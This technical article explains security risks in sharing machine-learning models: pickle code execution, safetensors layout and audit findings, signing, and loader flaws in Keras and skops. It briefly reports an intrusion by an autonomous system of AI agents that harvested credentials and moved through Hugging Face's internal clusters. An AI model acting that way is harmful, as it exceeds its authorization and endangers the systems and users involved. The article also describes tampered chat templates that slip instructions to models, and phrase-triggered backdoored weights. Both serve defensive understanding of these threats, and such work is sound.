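# Safe file formats and cryptographic signing for machine-learning models

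## What a downloaded model contains and where it can be tampered with

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behavior depends mainly on numbers, called weights, that its makers set by training it on data. A large model has billions of weights. Training is expensive, so most people who use a model download weights that someone else trained, usually from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish or download models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts downloads from such hubs at billions a month.

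Safe file formats and cryptographic signing defend against two different dangers in sharing models. Some model formats let a file contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. A safe format allows only data. Signing lets users detect whether someone swapped or altered the files after they left the publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a short value from the files, and the user checks that value before loading them.

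While a model runs, its weights are stored in memory as tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed shape and number type, for example 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. To share the model, the author's software writes the tensors to disk (serialization), and the user's software later rebuilds them from the file (deserialization). A checkpoint is the file or set of files that holds the saved weights, sometimes with other training state that lets the author resume training where it stopped.

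### The files in one repository

On a hub, a checkpoint sits in a repository, a directory with a version history in which each recorded change is a commit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, a language model released in August 2025, is a typical case. In October 2025 its directory on Hugging Face came to 41.3 GB and had a history of 16 commits by seven contributors. Besides a license, a usage policy and a descriptive page, it held these files:

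| File | Size | Contents | What a malicious edit could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| three `.safetensors` files | 13.8 GB together | the weights | change the model's behavior, perhaps only on chosen inputs |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 36.4 kB | a list of which file holds which tensor | make the loader take a tensor from the wrong file |
| `config.json` | 1.81 kB | the architecture: number of layers, vocabulary size and so on | make the loader build a different network, or fail |
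| `tokenizer.json` | 27.9 MB | rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | cut certain words so that the model no longer recognizes them |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 16.7 kB | a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | slip extra instructions into every conversation |
| `generation_config.json` | 177 bytes | default settings for producing text | make the output stop early or run on |

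That leaves about 27.5 GB in two folders, `metal` and `original`. A `.safetensors` file contains a header that describes the tensors, followed by their raw bytes. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that large models are split into several such files, or shards, so that a loader needs less memory at any one time.

The small files deserve as much attention as the weights. After the release, OpenAI edited both the chat template and the 177-byte settings file. The settings edit made a marker that the model writes when it calls an outside tool count as the end of its output. People who downloaded the model some weeks apart could therefore have identical weights but see the model stop at different points. An attacker who can edit these files can also change how the model behaves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several methods,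 including a tampered tokenizer that can change how a system splits dangerous strings and a malicious adapter (a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of a model) that can change behavior without altering the original weights.

Some repositories also contain Python code. The *gpt-oss-20b* directory listed none at its top level, because the common loading libraries already include code for that architecture. Repositories for newer or more unusual designs often include their own. The sample code on the page for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which lets the loading library run Python files from the repository. A user's copy of a later model in the series, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, contains 64 weight shards, most of them 9.81 GB, and at least four Python files totaling about 160 kB. Anyone who follows the sample code runs files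 like these with the full permissions of their account.

### From the author's machine to the user's

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues redraw a standard diagram of attacks on open-source software for machine-learning models. The original diagram shows eight points of attack between the source code and the consumer. Their version hardly differs, except that "build" becomes "train" and the package registry becomes the model hub. They note that machine-learning researchers have studied the poisoning of training data at length, but argue that real and potential attacks cover a much wider surface.

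The training code on the model author's machine depends on software packages by many other people. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, describe attacks that plant innocuous-looking code in such packages to weaken the trained model. The model's author then unknowingly uploads bad weights. Comparing the user's copy with the author's will never reveal this, because the two are identical.

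Uploading requires an account. The `push_to_hub` method in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, sends the files, and the hub accepts them from anyone with a suitable access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Anyone who steals the token can replace the weights, edit the template or add a Python file. Other attackers instead register a name that looks like a popular one. Kellas and colleagues count this technique, called typosquatting, among those that attackers have carried over from ordinary software.

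The hub itself can also be compromised. Its operator stores the files and controls what each visitor receives, so an attacker with deep enough access to its systems could alter any repository without stealing an author's token.

In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets and ran code on a company machine. The intruder, an autonomous system of AI agents, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the hub). It made a stronger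 claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had verified as clean. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls such findings bounded, because an intruder who shipped no unauthorized package may still have had the power to write one. There is no public sign that anyone altered a hosted model, but a user who wants to confirm this for a particular file needs to compare it with something that did not come from the hub's servers.

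Many companies download models from a mirror, a server that holds a copy of some of the hub's contents. Whoever controls the mirror can change a file for everyone who downloads from it, while the original page on the hub still looks normal. Checking the author's signature would reveal that the file had changed, but not which server it came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of one signed file on two registries. Both copies carry the same signature, so the user cannot tell from it which registry delivered the file.

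Comparing a converted model byte for byte with the author's files can't show whether it has been tampered with, because even a perfect conversion changes the bytes. People who run language models on their own computers often want GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and usually a chat template into a single file. OpenAI's directory for *gpt-oss-20b* listed no GGUF file at its top level, but ggml-org offers a GGUF version under its own account. Anyone who uses that version has to trust the converter as well as the author, since a dishonest converter could change the weights or the template.

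The last part is the loader, the software on the user's side that reads the files. In Transformers, the `from_pretrained` method downloads weights and configuration in one step and uses the safetensors version of the weights if there is one, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes. An attacker usually cannot change the loader but can influence which files it finds. This matters because older formats are still common. Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. Pickle is a Python format that can run code on loading. Authors who add a safetensors version often leave the pickle file in place.

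Users seldom check anything at this stage. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public scanner database had flagged as unsafe and searched GitHub for code that named them. They found 3,757 of the models in at least one project, and more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 repositories. They then extracted recurring code patterns from 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Scanners flag some harmless files, and a search for frequent patterns will miss a check that only a handful of projects perform, but it should have found one that was normal practice. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports a similar gap on company servers: some producers, including NVIDIA, sign models, but enforcing the signature check at download is still manual work.

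### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short, fixed-length output called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a single word or a 4.8 GB weight file. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the usual encoding, but their digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3 respectively. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as the first, so a user who has the right digest can hash the downloaded file and find out whether even one byte has changed.

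Download pages often print a file's digest next to the file. Users can compare it with the digest of their own copy to detect a damaged download. They can also detect a file altered by a dishonest mirror, provided they read the digest on the original page. The check fails if an attacker controls that page. Computing a digest takes no secret, so the attacker can replace both the file and the printed digest, and the user's comparison will still match. A digest that the user wrote down before the attack or got from a separate source would still reveal the change.

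A digital signature adds the missing secret, a private key that the author keeps while handing out a matching public key. The principle of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be shown with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's digest is 4. To sign the file, the author raises the digest to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Here 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves 16 as the signature. To check it, the user raises 16 to the third power and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4, the result equals the digest and the signature is valid.

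Now an attacker swaps in a file whose digest is 5. The old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. The matching signature is 14, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33, but computing it this way requires the private key. With a number as small as 33, the attacker could try every possibility. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which no known method finishes in a useful time, and real schemes add further safeguards to the arithmetic. They also hash the file first and sign only the digest, so the signing step itself takes no longer for a 40 GB model than for a text file. *Sentry* (2025) describes hashing before signing in Sigstore, a public toolset for signing software.

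The user still has to get the public key by a route that the attacker does not control. Otherwise the attacker can post a malicious file with a signature made by a new private key, along with the matching public key, and the signature check will pass. Unlike a bare digest, which can check only one file, the right public key lets the user check every file that the author signs with the corresponding private key, including future files.

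### Four questions about a downloaded model

Someone who is about to load a downloaded model has four separate things to find out:

1. Does loading it run code?
2. Are the bytes unchanged since the publisher released them?
3. Who published them?
4. Does the model behave well?

A file format affects only whether loading a file can run code. Kellas and colleagues tie a format's security to the range of operations that a file can request from the loader. Pickle permits nearly any operation, while a safetensors file encodes only weight values. But storing weights in safetensors does not restrict what other files in the download can do. The *Kimi K2.7 Code* copy, for example, has Python files alongside its safetensors shards.

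A signature lets users check who published a file and whether it has changed since it was signed. It doesn't prevent code from running when the file is loaded, since a signed pickle file runs its instructions just as an unsigned one does. It also protects only the files that the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines an attack through templates and metadata files, which publishers commonly leave out when they sign the weights. The attack works when only the weights are signed, but fails if the publisher signs the entire release, including templates, and the user verifies all of it when running the model. A signature also doesn't show that the publisher is trustworthy, because a typosquatter can sign files too.

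Neither a safe file format nor a signature shows that a model behaves well. Meiklejohn and colleagues claim only "a basic notion of integrity" for model signing. A publisher can train a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, save it as safetensors and sign the file. The file will load without running any code, every byte will match what the publisher signed, and the signature will correctly identify the publisher.

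## How loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years it was the usual way of saving models. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loader carries out in order. Most of them do simple things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but a few import a Python function and call it. Whoever wrote the file chose the function and its arguments, so loading a stranger's pickle runs any code the stranger put in it.

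### The pickle machine

In comments in the source file `pickletools.py`, Python's developers describe a pickle as a program for a small virtual machine. The machine's stack is a pile of objects, and each instruction can add objects to the top or remove them. Its memo is a numbered store for objects that the program will need again. The machine carries out each instruction, or opcode, exactly once and in order until it reaches STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the result.

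Loading a pickle of a simple object is harmless. Hugging Face's Hub documentation page *Pickle Scanning* breaks the pickle of a one-line string into five opcodes. Two give the format version and the length of what follows, one puts the string on the stack, one copies it to the memo, and STOP ends the program.

The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. The comments also list function calls as missing, but that is true only in the sense that a pickle can't define its own functions. It can call functions that already exist on the user's computer, and Python comes with functions that run shell commands, open network connections and delete files. Python's built-in `exec` function runs a string as Python code, so an attacker can use it to run the loops and conditions that the pickle machine lacks.

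Pickle uses one opcode to import a function and another to call it. GLOBAL reads the names of a module and a function from the file, imports the module, and puts the function on the stack. Newer pickles instead use STACK_GLOBAL, which does the same with names already on the stack. Importing alone can run code, because Python executes a module's top-level statements the first time a program imports it. REDUCE then takes the function and a tuple (a fixed list) of arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the return value back.

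BUILD fills in an existing object. It takes a set of names and values off the stack and passes them to the `__setstate__` method of the object underneath, or sets them as attributes if the object has no such method. This matters because an attacker's code can also run after loading. Kellas and colleagues consider files that replace one of the loaded model's methods with a reference to the attacker's code, which runs when the user's program calls that method.

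These four are the main opcodes to know, but *DITTO*, a study of pickle scanning (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists several more that create instances of a class or import a function by number. A file can therefore be unsafe even without REDUCE.

### Tracing a harmless file

The following file is 29 bytes long, counting its three line breaks. It calls Python's `print` function with the word "hello":

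```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

It uses the oldest version of the format, in which every opcode is a printable character. The loader works through it in six steps:

| Bytes | Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `print` | GLOBAL | imports the module `builtins` and adds its function `print` | `print` |
| `(` | MARK | adds a marker | `print`, marker |
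| `S'hello'` | STRING | adds the text | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | packs everything above the marker into a tuple and drops the marker | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `R` | REDUCE | takes both off, calls `print('hello')` and adds the return value | `None` |
| `.` | STOP | takes off the top object and returns it to the caller | empty |

The fifth step prints the word on the screen. Since `print` has nothing to return, the caller receives Python's empty value, `None`. An example in the documentation for Python's *pickle* module uses the same opcodes to pass a command to the operating system's shell. That command only echoes a greeting, but a destructive one would be just as easy to write.

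The loading function returns an object only when it reaches STOP. By then REDUCE has already made its call, so it is too late to check whether the object is really a model, and the object may well pass that check anyway. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists the opcodes of two pickles of the same small neural network, one ordinary and one tampered with. The tampered pickle is 82 bytes longer. Its extra instructions run first and use `exec` to run a command that deletes every file on the machine. The instructions that build the real network follow. If the command did something less noticeable, the user would get a working model and no sign that anything else had happened.

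The `pickletools` module displays a pickle's instructions without executing them, and Python's developers recommend it for files from untrusted sources. The command `python -m pickle` also displays a file's contents, but it loads the file first.

### Why Python allows it

Few people write opcodes by hand. The calls in a pickle usually come from a method named `__reduce__`, which any class can define to specify how to rebuild its objects. The method returns a function and a tuple of arguments, sometimes with further items such as the object's saved state. Python runs the method while saving and writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, followed by REDUCE. This class produces a pickle that does the same as the traced file:

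```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello",)
```

The saved file contains the name `print` and the word "hello" but no trace of the class `Greeting`. Loading the file doesn't require the class, so users can't protect themselves by keeping a clean copy of the class.

Ordinary libraries rely on the same method. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights from disk, with the filename as its argument. Pickle has no opcode for such an object, so the loader must call the library's code to recreate it. The file stores the names of functions and classes, not their code. Python's developers chose this so that the author of a class can fix a bug in it and users can still load objects they saved earlier.

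Calling functions is therefore part of the design, and no patch can remove it without breaking pickle. Early versions of Python checked whether the author of a class or function had marked it as safe to unpickle, but the developers removed these checks in Python 2.3, released in 2003. They explained in comments, preserved in Android's copy of the code, that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety and that no use case justified the effort. Strangers exchanging millions of models would arguably be such a use case, but that came more than a decade later. By then many pickles existed, and the developers had committed to never changing the meaning of an opcode, so that old files would stay readable. Instead of a fix, they offer a warning near the top of the module's documentation never to unpickle data that may come from an untrusted source or that someone may have tampered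 with.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building and training models, saves with pickle by default. Since version 1.6.0 its `torch.save` function has written an uncompressed ZIP archive with the pickle as one file among several. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives the layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl      the pickle
├── byteorder     the order of bytes within a number
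├── data/
│   ├── 0         raw numbers
│   ├── 1         raw numbers
│   └── ...
└── version       a version number for the loader
```

The weights are in `data/`, with one binary file per storage. A storage is a block of memory that one or more tensors use. The pickle contains the tensors' names and shapes and the instructions for rebuilding them. For each one, these instructions refer to a storage and call a PyTorch function that creates a tensor of the right shape from that storage. In one of PyTorch's examples, a program saves a tensor of nine numbers and a second tensor made of every other number in the first. The archive contains only one storage, and the pickle describes how to read each tensor from it.

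Almost all of a large checkpoint is inert data, and the part that can run code is small enough to disassemble and read. Harmless checkpoints also import and call functions, at least once per tensor, so finding the REDUCE opcode in `data.pkl` doesn't show that a file is malicious. A reviewer has to check which functions the file imports. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default blocked any function outside a fixed list, but a program can turn this off.

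A file's name does not reliably show whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch checkpoints usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, and on Hugging Face many are named `pytorch_model.bin`. Other Python tools for saving data, such as joblib and dill, also write pickles. Casey and colleagues therefore identified file formats by their first bytes. A ZIP archive begins with the letters PK, and a bare pickle in any recent version of the format begins with the hexadecimal byte 80 (the traced file, which uses the oldest version, begins with a `c`). An extension can also wrongly suggest a pickle. Qin and colleagues tested 1,266 files that had a suspicious extension but no valid scan result from the hub, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

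### How common pickle still is

PyTorch's predecessor, Torch, used the programming language Lua and had its own file format. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, PyTorch uses pickle because it made saving robust and conformed to Python's standards, although it meant less control and files that Lua programs couldn't read. Researchers also don't have to design a file layout, because one call to `torch.save` stores weights, settings and any custom data structure that pickle can handle.

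Machine-learning researchers mostly work in Python, and pickle spread with PyTorch. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models relied on it in 2023. The most detailed study is by Kellas and colleagues, who measured repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. Over that time the number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last measurement, 44.9% had pickle files and 21% offered the model only as pickle. (Kellas and colleagues also mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%; they do not explain the difference.) The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded on the hub and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

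Repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month by March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer*. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, which the Transformers library prefers. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, which better indicates how often users had to unpickle a file. Much of the increase also came from the hub's own growth, since the number of repositories above the download threshold rose sevenfold over the study.

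Kellas and colleagues thought pickle was still in use partly because PyTorch users were used to it and partly because models were hard to convert to other formats. They expected the risk to last for several more years.

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 newer repositories, which had appeared on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44.9%, which includes repositories of any age. Together, the two figures suggest that most people who publish a popular model now avoid pickle, while the older files stay online. Still, the most popular pickle file in the new repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

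### What malicious pickles have done

In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful payloads on the Hugging Face hub in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. About 95% of the models JFrog flagged were PyTorch models, and the rest used Keras, another machine-learning library, according to the news item *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

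The case that drew the most attention was a PyTorch model named `goober2`, uploaded by a new user. Loading it opened a reverse shell, which connected the victim's computer to a remote machine and let whoever controlled that machine run commands on the victim's. The remote machine's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same payload with a different address in another user's upload, whose page told visitors not to download it. JFrog then let the payload connect from an isolated server stocked with fake credentials to see what the attacker would do. The connection dropped after a day, and the attacker had sent no commands.

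JFrog acknowledges that security researchers may well have made these models. It wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers or bug hunters showing that they could run code, for instance by opening the calculator on a Mac. A model that opens a working reverse shell to a real address is still dangerous to whoever loads it. Users complained about a payload in another model from the second account, which Hugging Face then blocked.

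Later studies add samples of malicious models but do not give a complete count. Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious models and pickle programs that two scanning projects had found on Hugging Face. The payloads included code to read sensitive files, make network connections and open reverse shells. Earlier reports that they cite also describe credential theft and system fingerprinting (collecting details that identify a machine). One of those reports found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. Almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

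These confirmed cases are far fewer than the nearly 17,000 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues started from, but many such flags are probably false alarms. Hugging Face had labeled as "unsafe" 21 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in new, popular repositories, but Qin and colleagues treated all 21 as benign when they compared scanners.

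## Choosing a format for the weights

A publisher can avoid pickle's main danger by saving the weights in a format that cannot call functions. The best-known is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file contains little besides tensors, so the user has to get a description of the neural network elsewhere. Some other formats include that description, but their loaders have to turn untrusted data into working software, and researchers have found several ways to exploit that step.

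### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, which includes the format's specification, divides a file into three parts:

1. The first eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first.
2. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. It lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The reference loader, which the format's own developers maintain, accepts a header of at most 100 MB.
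3. The rest of the file contains the raw bytes of the tensors, one after another.

The header records each tensor's position as two offsets from the start of the data, one for the tensor's first byte and one for the byte just after its last. The header can also have a `__metadata__` entry for free-form notes, in which every value must be a string.

A file small enough to work out by hand might contain a 2×2 tensor named `a`, with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and a tensor named `b` with the two values 5 and 6. As a 32-bit floating-point number, each value takes four bytes, so `a` takes 16 bytes and `b` takes 8, which makes 24 bytes of data. Written without spaces, the header is one line:

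```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
```

This line has 112 characters of one byte each. The reference library pads a header with spaces until its length is a multiple of eight, but 112 already is one. The whole file therefore has 8 + 112 + 24 = 144 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `70 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | the header has 112 bytes |
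| 8–119 | the text above | the header |
| 120–135 | `00 00 80 3F`, `00 00 00 40`, `00 00 40 40`, `00 00 80 40` | tensor `a`: 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 136–143 | `00 00 A0 40`, `00 00 C0 40` | tensor `b`: 5, 6 |

A PyTorch checkpoint of the same tensors would contain the name of a function for the loader to call, but the safetensors header has no field for one. If someone replaced `F32` with `print`, the loader would report an error because no number type has that name.

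### What the loader checks

The reference loader is written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Its source code, *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, shows what it checks before it returns any tensor:

| Requirement | Example of a file that fails |
|---|---|
| The file has at least eight bytes | an empty file |
| The header length is at most 100,000,000 bytes | a file with a huge header meant to exhaust the computer's memory |
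| The header fits inside the file | the 144-byte file with its header length changed to 200 |
| The header is valid text and valid JSON with the expected fields | a tensor with the number type `print` |
| Each tensor starts exactly where the one before it ended | `b` starting at offset 12, inside `a` |
| The computed size of each tensor fits in the computer's integer type | a shape with absurdly large dimensions |
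| Each tensor fills a whole number of bytes | three 4-bit numbers |
| The computed size matches the offsets | a 2×2 tensor of 32-bit numbers with offsets 12 bytes apart |
| The last tensor ends where the file ends | a file with extra data at the end |

Because of the last requirement, the loader rejects a file with even one appended byte. With an extra byte, the small file has 145 bytes, but its header still puts the end of the last tensor at offset 24. The loader adds 24, the 112 bytes of the header and the 8 bytes of the length field, gets 144, and stops with the error `MetadataIncompleteBuffer`. Changing the header length to 113 would make the total match the file size, but the loader would then read the first byte of tensor `a` as part of the header, and that byte is not valid JSON.

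An attacker who also rewrites the header can still add bytes to the file by declaring another tensor to hold them, because the loader has no way to check which tensors the model should have. The loader would never run these bytes, and an auditor can find them by comparing the tensor names in the header with those the model's architecture requires.

Requiring that tensors neither overlap nor leave gaps also limits memory use. If tensors could overlap, a small file could describe thousands of large tensors that all used the same bytes, and a program that copied each one would run out of memory.

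The loader does not check the values in a tensor, so they can include infinity or NaN, a code for an undefined result. It also does not enforce the specification's rule that the header must begin with an opening brace, because the developers have disabled that test. This probably does no harm in the reference loader, but a program that follows the specification strictly might refuse a file that the reference loader accepts.

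### Loading only part of a model

Safetensors also loads quickly, which probably helped it spread as much as its safety did. Without memory mapping, a program copies a file from disk into memory and then often copies the numbers again into tensors. Safetensors supports memory mapping, in which the operating system makes the file appear as part of the program's memory and fetches each piece from disk when the program first uses it. A tensor can then use the file's bytes without a second copy. To use a graphics processor (GPU), the program still has to copy the numbers into the GPU's own memory.

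The offsets also let a program load one tensor without reading the others, which is called lazy loading. To load `b` from the small file, the program reads the first 120 bytes, finds the offsets 16 and 24, and reads bytes 136 to 143. It could also read only the second row of `a`, in bytes 128 to 135. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* gives code for loading part of a tensor.

Lazy loading is most useful when several GPUs share a model and each needs only some of the weights. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with ten minutes for regular PyTorch weights. Lazy loading also helps auditors, who can list every tensor in a 10 GB file by reading only its header.

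Because the header is at the front of the file, adding a tensor or a longer note can change the header's length and move all the data after it, so the program has to rewrite the file. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* lists this placement as one of the format's minor design flaws.

### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors the default in its own libraries, Hugging Face arranged an outside review with EleutherAI, a research group, and the company Stability AI. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent one week on the review in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational and one unrated.

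EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* stresses that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is true of the format, but the unrated finding was that a script for converting PyTorch checkpoints could run code from the pickle it was converting.

One medium-severity finding was that the loader, at the time, checked that the tensors followed one another but didn't compare the end of the last one with the length of the file. A safetensors file would therefore still load after someone appended data to it. This allowed polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. For example, Keras saves models as ZIP archives, which can have unrelated data in front of them, so someone could append a Keras model to a safetensors file. Two programs would then load different models from the same file, and a company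 might test the harmless model and deploy the other. Comparing digests or checking a signature wouldn't reveal the problem, because both programs read identical bytes.

The auditors built such files with four other formats. Their report is another example, since the PDF is also a ZIP archive containing the samples. Hugging Face fixed the flaw by adding the length check that rejects the 145-byte file.

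The auditors also described a way to make a polyglot that is harder than appending. Many formats begin with a fixed marker, and an attacker can choose a safetensors header length whose bytes match one. The limit on header size rules out many of these markers. For instance, a PDF can begin with the characters `%PDF-1.7`, which would be a header length of about four quintillion bytes. The auditors recommended giving safetensors its own marker and version number, but the current specification has neither.

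The auditors rated as low a problem with JSON that is harder to fix. The JSON standard doesn't specify what a program should do when a name appears twice, as in this shortened header:

```
{"a":{... "data_offsets":[0,16]}, "a":{... "data_offsets":[16,32]}}
```

When a name appears twice in a JSON object, Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser keeps the first. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the reference loader rejected files with duplicate names, but that some independent safetensors loaders already used more tolerant parsers. Two of these loaders could load different weights from the same file without any change to its digest. The auditors wanted a later version of the format to replace JSON with a simple binary layout. Hugging Face kept JSON and added a rule against duplicate names to the specification, with a warning that "not all parsers may respect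 this". Anyone who uses another loader should test it with a duplicate name.

Trail of Bits checked the fixes in April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For three of the nine, including the one about duplicate names, Hugging Face had only changed the documentation or added a warning. The remaining finding was about tensors with no elements, which Hugging Face banned at first but had to allow again because PyTorch and other libraries write them.

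The audit was a good sign for the design, but it covered only one version of the code, from March 2023. The library has since added number types smaller than a byte, among other changes. The auditors also warned that a review of limited length cannot find every flaw.

### From Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation

Hugging Face no longer controls the Safetensors format alone. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, now holds the project's trademark and code repository and is responsible for its governance. The foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) announced the change on April 8, though PyTorch's *Safetensors* page dates the contribution to March. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the project's two core maintainers still lead the daily work, and neither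 the format nor the programming interface has changed.

A plan to use safetensors inside PyTorch itself is more important for security. Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team so that the format "may be used within PyTorch core" to save models. Changing the default for `torch.save` could do more than years of warnings have. Safetensors would not replace pickle completely, because a training checkpoint can contain arbitrary Python objects, which safetensors cannot store. The announcement gives no date, and old checkpoints would remain online.

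### Formats that hold more than weights

Loading a safetensors file gives the user a set of named tensors. To get a working model, the software also needs the architecture, meaning the layers and the order in which the numbers pass through them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) calls a format self-contained if one file is enough to rebuild the whole model. It also distinguishes data-based formats, which describe the model in a notation such as JSON, from code-based formats such as pickle, which save program objects directly.

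Safetensors stores a model's weights as data but doesn't include its architecture, so the code for the architecture has to come from a library such as Transformers or from Python files in the repository. Digregorio and colleagues point out that users of any weights-only format still have to trust whoever supplies that code.

A self-contained format can be unsafe even if it is data-based, because the loader has to act on the file's description of the model. The damage a malicious file can do depends on what the description can make the loader do. The risk is low for XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, because its models all have the same structure and its JSON files only need to fill in the details.

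ONNX can describe many more kinds of model. It is a format for moving models between frameworks (the libraries used to build and run them). An ONNX file contains the model's weights and a graph of standard mathematical operators, such as matrix multiplication. The software that runs the model supplies the code for each operator. The developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, call ONNX the most secure way to save their models, but Casey and colleagues list it with pickle among the formats that let an attacker inject code. Digregorio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the set of operators is limited, and their explanation is more convincing for a file that uses only standard operators. A model can also use custom operators from an external library, and a user who installs that library runs its code.

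Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and a converted model is good for making predictions but less suitable for further training. ONNX's encoding also limits a single file to 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in additional files. A publisher who signs such a model has to sign every file.

SavedModel, a format from Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, also stores a graph and weights as data. But its graph can use a much wider range of operations, including some that read and write files. TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, which uses legitimate TensorFlow functions to access files and send network messages. These functions run when the user puts data through the model, so the attack can happen even after the file has loaded without incident.

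Keras, which many developers use on top of TensorFlow, has its own format. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a `config.json` that describes the layers. A Lambda layer can contain Python code that the model's author wrote. Safe mode, which is on by default, makes Keras refuse to load this code. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, also uses JSON in a ZIP archive. It lists the types in the file that it doesn't trust and loads the file only if the user approves them.

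### Six flaws in two safe loaders

The developers of Keras and skops both promised that their libraries could rebuild a complete model from an untrusted file without running an attacker's code. Digregorio and colleagues searched the source code of both libraries for ways around this protection. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each library, and every one let an attacker run any code during loading. They reported the flaws privately, and both teams of developers released fixes in 2025.

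The first Keras flaw let a model file run code much as a pickle does. For each layer, `config.json` names a module and a class for the loader to import. But the loader also accepted ordinary Python functions from any module. In place of a layer, a file could name a function that starts other programs, and Keras would call it. Keras 3.9 limited imports to an allowlist made up mainly of Keras's own modules.

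That still left functions inside Keras, including one that turns safe mode off and another that loads a model. A malicious file could use a Lambda layer to call both and load a second model without safe mode's protection. The developers responded with a stricter check on the type of each imported object and a denylist of internal functions.

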